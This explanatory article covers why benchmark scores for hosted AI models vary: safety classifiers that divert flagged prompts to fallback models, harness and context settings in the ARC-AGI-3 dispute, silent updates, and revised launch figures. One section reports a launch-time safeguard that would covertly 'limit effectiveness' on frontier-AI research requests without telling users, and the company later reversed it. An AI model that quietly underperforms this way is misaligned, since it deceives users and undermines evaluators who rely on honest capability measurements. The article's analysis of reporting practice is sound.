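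Keeping the data on the customer's side would let the provider keep looking for patterns. OpenAI is planning something similar, called Private Safety Processing, which would report the type of suspicious activity but not the text. This would suit a benchmark organiser who worries about the provider's staff or theft from its servers, but it wouldn't fully satisfy one who distrusts the provider itself, because, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out, software has to unlock the data to scan it. At the time of that article, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

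Fresh questions are the only remedy in the table that lets organisers test hosted models without the provider's cooperation on storage. An organiser can write a new set, run every model on the same day and then publish the questions, so nothing is left to leak. The main drawback is the labour. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation had between two and ten people attempt each task and kept only the tasks that at least two of them solved. A model released a month later would also miss the test, and if the organiser ran it on the published questions, it might already have been trained on them.

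Running the model where the questions are already stored gives the strongest protection. In the ARC Prize competition, entries run without internet access on limited hardware, so the tasks never reach a model provider. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. To fit the model onto four graphics cards, Frieder removed parts of it and stored much of the rest at very low precision. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in a run limited to twelve hours.

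With this protection, the winning entry in 2025 scored only 24.03% on the private set. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), while the best hosted model on the foundation's list, GPT-6.2, scored 95.8% on the semi-private set. Those two scores come from different tasks, and the winner built its system specially for the competition, so the difference of about five points is only a rough guide.

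Hosted models could in principle take the same test if providers installed them on sealed machines that hide the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the provider. This would require far more of a company than promising to delete some prompts, because the weights are among its most valuable secrets. A retention waiver and a supply of new questions are probably enough for a yearly puzzle benchmark. A sealed machine makes more sense for a test whose questions would be dangerous to leak, such as one containing working attacks on real software.

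## Refusals, substituted models and changing settings

Two scores published under one model name can come from different systems. A provider may have a weaker model answer some of the questions, as happened with Claude Fable 5 on the day it launched in June 2026. It may also change its safety filters without changing the model's name. The tester's choice of settings can affect scores as much.

### What happened to a flagged prompt

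Safety classifiers checked each prompt sent to Fable 5. Anthropic set them to catch requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. The company wanted to release the model quickly, so it made the classifiers broad and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests.

What happened to a flagged prompt depended on how the tester accessed the model. In Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5, which is called fallback. Through the API, the tester got a refusal unless they had switched on an option that passed the prompt to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had promised to inform users of every fallback, but Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A tester who saved only the answers would have credited Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

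Fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions involved fallback, but the rate can be much higher on benchmarks because many focus on subjects the classifiers screen for. Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. In Anthropic's own run of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, 20.9% of trials hit a refusal and fell back partway through, according to Digital Applied (2026).

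### Three ways to score a refusal

A tester can count the substitute model's answers, count every refusal as a failure, or leave out the flagged items. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, published scores for Fable 5 under the first two methods. On GPQA-Diamond, the model scored 93.18% and ranked second with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

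These scores differ only on the questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. They made up 37.6% of the test, or about 75 of its 198 questions. Opus 4.8 therefore gave about two-fifths of the correct answers counted in the 93.18% score.

The two scores also set a minimum for Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered. If Opus 4.8 got every refused question right, Fable 5 refused 37.6% of the test and got 89% of the rest right. If Opus 4.8 made mistakes, Fable 5 refused more questions and was more accurate on those it answered. In both cases, the 55.56% score mainly reflects how many questions the filter blocked.

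Vals AI's overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, because it included just one of the four benchmarks that the refusals mainly affected. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the four as Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU. The change log in Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) shows that in June the index contained only finance and coding tests, so Terminal-Bench was the one it included.

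Terminal-Bench made up a quarter of the coding score, and Vals AI gave coding a weight of 1.4 against 2.0 for finance, so Terminal-Bench's share of the index was 0.25 × 1.4/3.4, or about a tenth. If no other test score fell, the index's fall of 0.22 points corresponds to a fall of about two points on Terminal-Bench. The index looked stable because it contained almost none of the subjects that the classifiers blocked, so it can't be used to judge how well the model works for chemists.

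In September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave the number of affected tasks and both scores for two tests, so the third score can be calculated. The last column of this table is calculated from the published figures.

| Test and model | Fallback answers count | Fallback counts as failure | Flagged tasks left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond, Fable 5 | 93.2% | 55.6% | At least 89% |
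| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

On SRE Bench, a fallback model helped with 195 of 262 tasks, and the three scores differ by a factor of almost four. A customer can expect roughly 22.9% with fallback on and roughly 10.7% with it off. The 41.8% score is closest to what Fable 5.1 can do by itself, but it covers only the 67 tasks that the classifiers let through, which may be easier or harder than the others. Comparing it with another model's score requires dropping the same 195 tasks for that model too.

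Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers in Fable 5's score and labelled the model "adaptive reasoning with max effort and Opus 4.8 as fallback model". Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, with fallback on 9% of the questions. Opus 4.8 alone scored more than seven points lower. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the fallback questions as on the others, counting them as failures would lower Fable 5's score by about four points and leave it in the lead, so the scoring rule probably didn't decide the ranking.

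### The 22% on Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam is a set of long professional tasks that a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, developed with more than 250 experts. The results reported for Fable 5 on it are inconsistent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards affected about 35% of tasks. It gives a pass rate of 22.8% on unaffected tasks, 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. But if 35% of tasks were diverted, the overall rate should be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%. The overall rate would be 22.0% only if about 15% of tasks were diverted.

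*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) also gives 22.0% for Fable 5 in Claude Code, in a table that doesn't separate diverted tasks. No whole number of passes on the 152 public tasks gives 22.0%, so the figure probably averages repeated runs of some tasks. The split would fit a single run with 23 passes on 101 untouched tasks and nine on 51 diverted ones, or 21.1% overall. Most likely, then, the 35% is roughly right, and the split and the total come from different sets of runs.

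The missing point doesn't affect the ranking. Fable 5 would still be third in the main list, behind two systems built on GPT-5.5. The diverted share matters much more if diverted tasks count as failures. With about 35% of tasks diverted, Fable 5's score would drop to 15%, slightly below the 15.8% that Opus 4.8 achieved by itself. With 15% diverted, its score would be 19%.

On tasks like these, the switch can come after the first model has done part of the work. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, reports in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* that most of the model's refusals on several of its benchmarks came after the analysis had begun. In the median case, Fable 5.1 had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. If a fallback model then finishes the task, the result reflects both models' work, and leaving the task out discards some of Fable 5.1's.

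### A limit that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which Anthropic described in the model's system card, a long technical report. When a request appeared to be aimed at developing frontier language models, Anthropic would "limit effectiveness" without telling the user.

AI researchers objected loudly, and Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic also revised the system card to describe the new safeguard.

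Anthropic originally reasoned that a visible safeguard has to be broad, because people can probe it and reword a request until it gets through, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. In a statement quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the company warned that the change would mean more false positives for a while. Those false positives would be a real burden on ordinary users.

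The hidden safeguard triggered on only 0.03% of queries, but Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a visible one triggering ten times as often would do less damage, because people who fear sabotage start to suspect it behind every odd result.

His argument is even stronger for benchmarks. At 0.03%, a general test of 10,000 prompts would contain about three affected answers, too few to change the score. But a benchmark of AI research consists almost entirely of the kind of request the safeguard targeted. One such benchmark, Vals AI's RSI Index, has five tasks in which a model does language-model research by itself. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 35.03% on it and Claude Opus 5 scored 32.10%.

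If a visible fallback interferes with such a test, the tester can count the affected tasks, publish scores with and without them, or ask Anthropic for an exemption. If the limit is hidden, a low score could mean either that the model can't do the research or that Anthropic has held it back. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the limit applies each time. This is especially bad for people who use these tests to judge how close AI is to automating its own development, since they would unknowingly underestimate how close it is.

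### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI objected to how the ARC Prize Foundation had tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published on July 29, 2026, reported a score of 38.3% for the model, whose official score was 7.8%.

The main difference between the harnesses was what they kept in the model's context. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only the record of moves and some brief notes, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning from one action to the next and, when the conversation grew too long, replaced the history with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. With OpenAI's harness, the model needed only about a sixth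 as many output tokens.

The 7.8% and the 38.3% also come from different games. OpenAI used the public set, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% with the official harness. On the same set, the score therefore rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, which is slightly less than threefold, whereas comparing the two headline figures gives almost fivefold. The public set has only 25 games, so a single game can change the score by up to four percentage points.

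The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2%. The two scores come from different harnesses and different sets of games, so they can't show which model is better. Opus 5 also scores much higher with a different harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score for Opus 5 in the company's own software. The post advertises the company's product, and the games were presumably the public ones, because outsiders can't get the others.

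OpenAI argued that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and Codex both retain it. A test that discards that reasoning measures a system few customers use. The ARC Prize Foundation wanted one plain harness for every model because this makes comparisons fairer and weaknesses easier to see. A provider that designs its own test conditions can keep adjusting them until its model scores well.

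François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, accepted much of OpenAI's case. He would still exclude harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but he considered general API settings fair if every customer can use them. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

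His position is sensible, because a shared harness can handicap one company's model more than another's. The Decoder suggested that the foundation may have connected to GPT-5.6 Sol through an older type of API that lacked features the Claude API offered.

### Two harnesses, two scores

The foundation later began to report both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives semi-private scores for OpenAI's next flagship model at six levels of reasoning. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The provider adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

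| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra solved almost everything at every level of reasoning effort, while its score with the standard harness depended heavily on the level. At maximum effort, switching from the standard harness to the adapter added 36 points, ten times the average gap that Wang and colleagues found between APIs and chat apps. The adapter was also cheaper at every level, though all twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 cap in the foundation's testing policy.

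The standard harness score is better for comparing models under the same conditions, while developers can use the adapter score to judge what to expect from OpenAI's own context features. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains both conditions beside the results.

People still mix the scores despite the labels. A widely repeated comparison after the launch put GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that it had made this mistake itself and points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

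An intermediary can change settings too. In *Claude Fable 5 take two* (2026), the security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 through the coding tool Cursor. During the run, Cursor supplied some versions of the model with reasoning on and others with it off, probably because Cursor was still adjusting its connection to the model. Endor Labs saw no fallback to Opus 4.8 but couldn't rule it out. The result therefore comes from a mixture of settings that another team would struggle to recreate.

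### Changes after the test

Providers also change a system after testers have published its score. After Fable 5 returned in July, it scored ten points lower on Mercor's software-engineering test. Nearly all of that loss came from tasks that involve debugging from the records of running software, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On tasks that involve connecting software systems, the score fell by two points. Mercor had a likely explanation because Anthropic had announced its new classifier, but testers would not have had one after an unannounced update.

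Testers can watch for silent updates by regularly rerunning a fixed set of questions. Wang and colleagues found 96.9% agreement between API runs. At that rate, chance alone would change about six results out of 200, and the total would usually move by less than 2.5 points. A drop of five points would be good evidence of a change, but testers couldn't tell from it whether the provider had altered the model, the filter or the servers. AI Stupid Level's *Claude Fable 5.1* applies the same idea to small coding tasks and compares recent results with a baseline. Some of its figures come from only four or seven runs, too few to detect a small change.

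Benchmarks also change. Vals AI reported an index score of 75.15% for Fable 5 at launch, but its page for the model later gave 66.54%, after the company had replaced several of the index's tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on the 147 tasks in an archived version of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* and 43.4% on the 122 tasks in version 1.1. Those percentages correspond to about 56 and 53 passes. Removing 25 tasks, of which the model had passed about three, would be enough to produce the higher score without any improvement in the model.

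Providers sometimes retire a model altogether. Many researchers had published experiments using OpenAI's original Codex, a model for writing code. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model in three days. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept it available through its research access programme, so researchers needed admission to that programme to repeat the experiments. OpenAI has since reused the name for its coding tool, so a score for "Codex" needs a date to show which product was tested.

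A provider can also keep a model available but withdraw a function that a test needs. Before a language model chooses its next token, it calculates a probability for each possible one. If the API returns these probabilities, a tester can score a multiple-choice question by comparing those of A, B, C and D, and can see how confident the model was. OpenAI returned some of them for its GPT-3 models but left them out when it opened the ChatGPT API in March 2023. It added them in December 2023 but omitted them from its o1 reasoning models in 2024. Token probabilities can help competitors copy a model, so a company has a reason to withhold them. But a benchmark that relies on them can't include a model whose API withholds them unless the tester scores the model's written answers instead, which is a different test.

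### A complete score report

For an ordinary benchmark, Reuel and colleagues treat the temperature and the token limit as the minimum to report. These settings are far from enough for a hosted model that has a filter and may be replaced by a substitute. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation also publishes replays of each model's games, and its configuration files must list any extra tools, such as code execution.

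A report also needs a record of corrections, which would take a company very little effort to provide. According to The Next Web, the magazine Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. The FrontierMath score for a competitor, Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitBench score rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points with the checkpoint, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought such late revisions were normal but suggested that companies should have to say what changed.

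Vals AI's result for Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a good example to follow for a full report. The table lists what Vals AI published with the score and which details would complete the record.

| Item | Published with the score | What to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Claude Fable 5.1, released September 1, 2026 | The exact API name, and whether it always refers to the same version |
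| Access surface | Anthropic as provider, with fallback on its servers | The type of API and the data-retention terms |
| Date | September 1, 2026 | The first and last day of testing |
| Test | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 267 results | The number of different tasks and of attempts at each |
| Settings | Maximum effort, temperature 1.0, limit of 128,000 output tokens | The system prompt and any time limit |
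| Harness | | Its name and version, the tools it allows, and how it handles long contexts |
| Fallback models | Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Which of them took over each flagged task, and at what point |
| Flagged tasks | 23 of 267 used a fallback | Any that ended without an answer |
| Score with fallback | 85.02% | The standard error |
| Score with fallback as failure | 79.03% | The score without the flagged tasks, 86.5% |
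| Corrections | | The date, old figure and reason for each change |

The tester already has most of the added details or can save them automatically. A leaderboard with room for only one line could still print: "Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic API, maximum effort, September 1, 2026: 85.0% with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallback on 23 of 267 results; 79.0% if those 23 count as failures."
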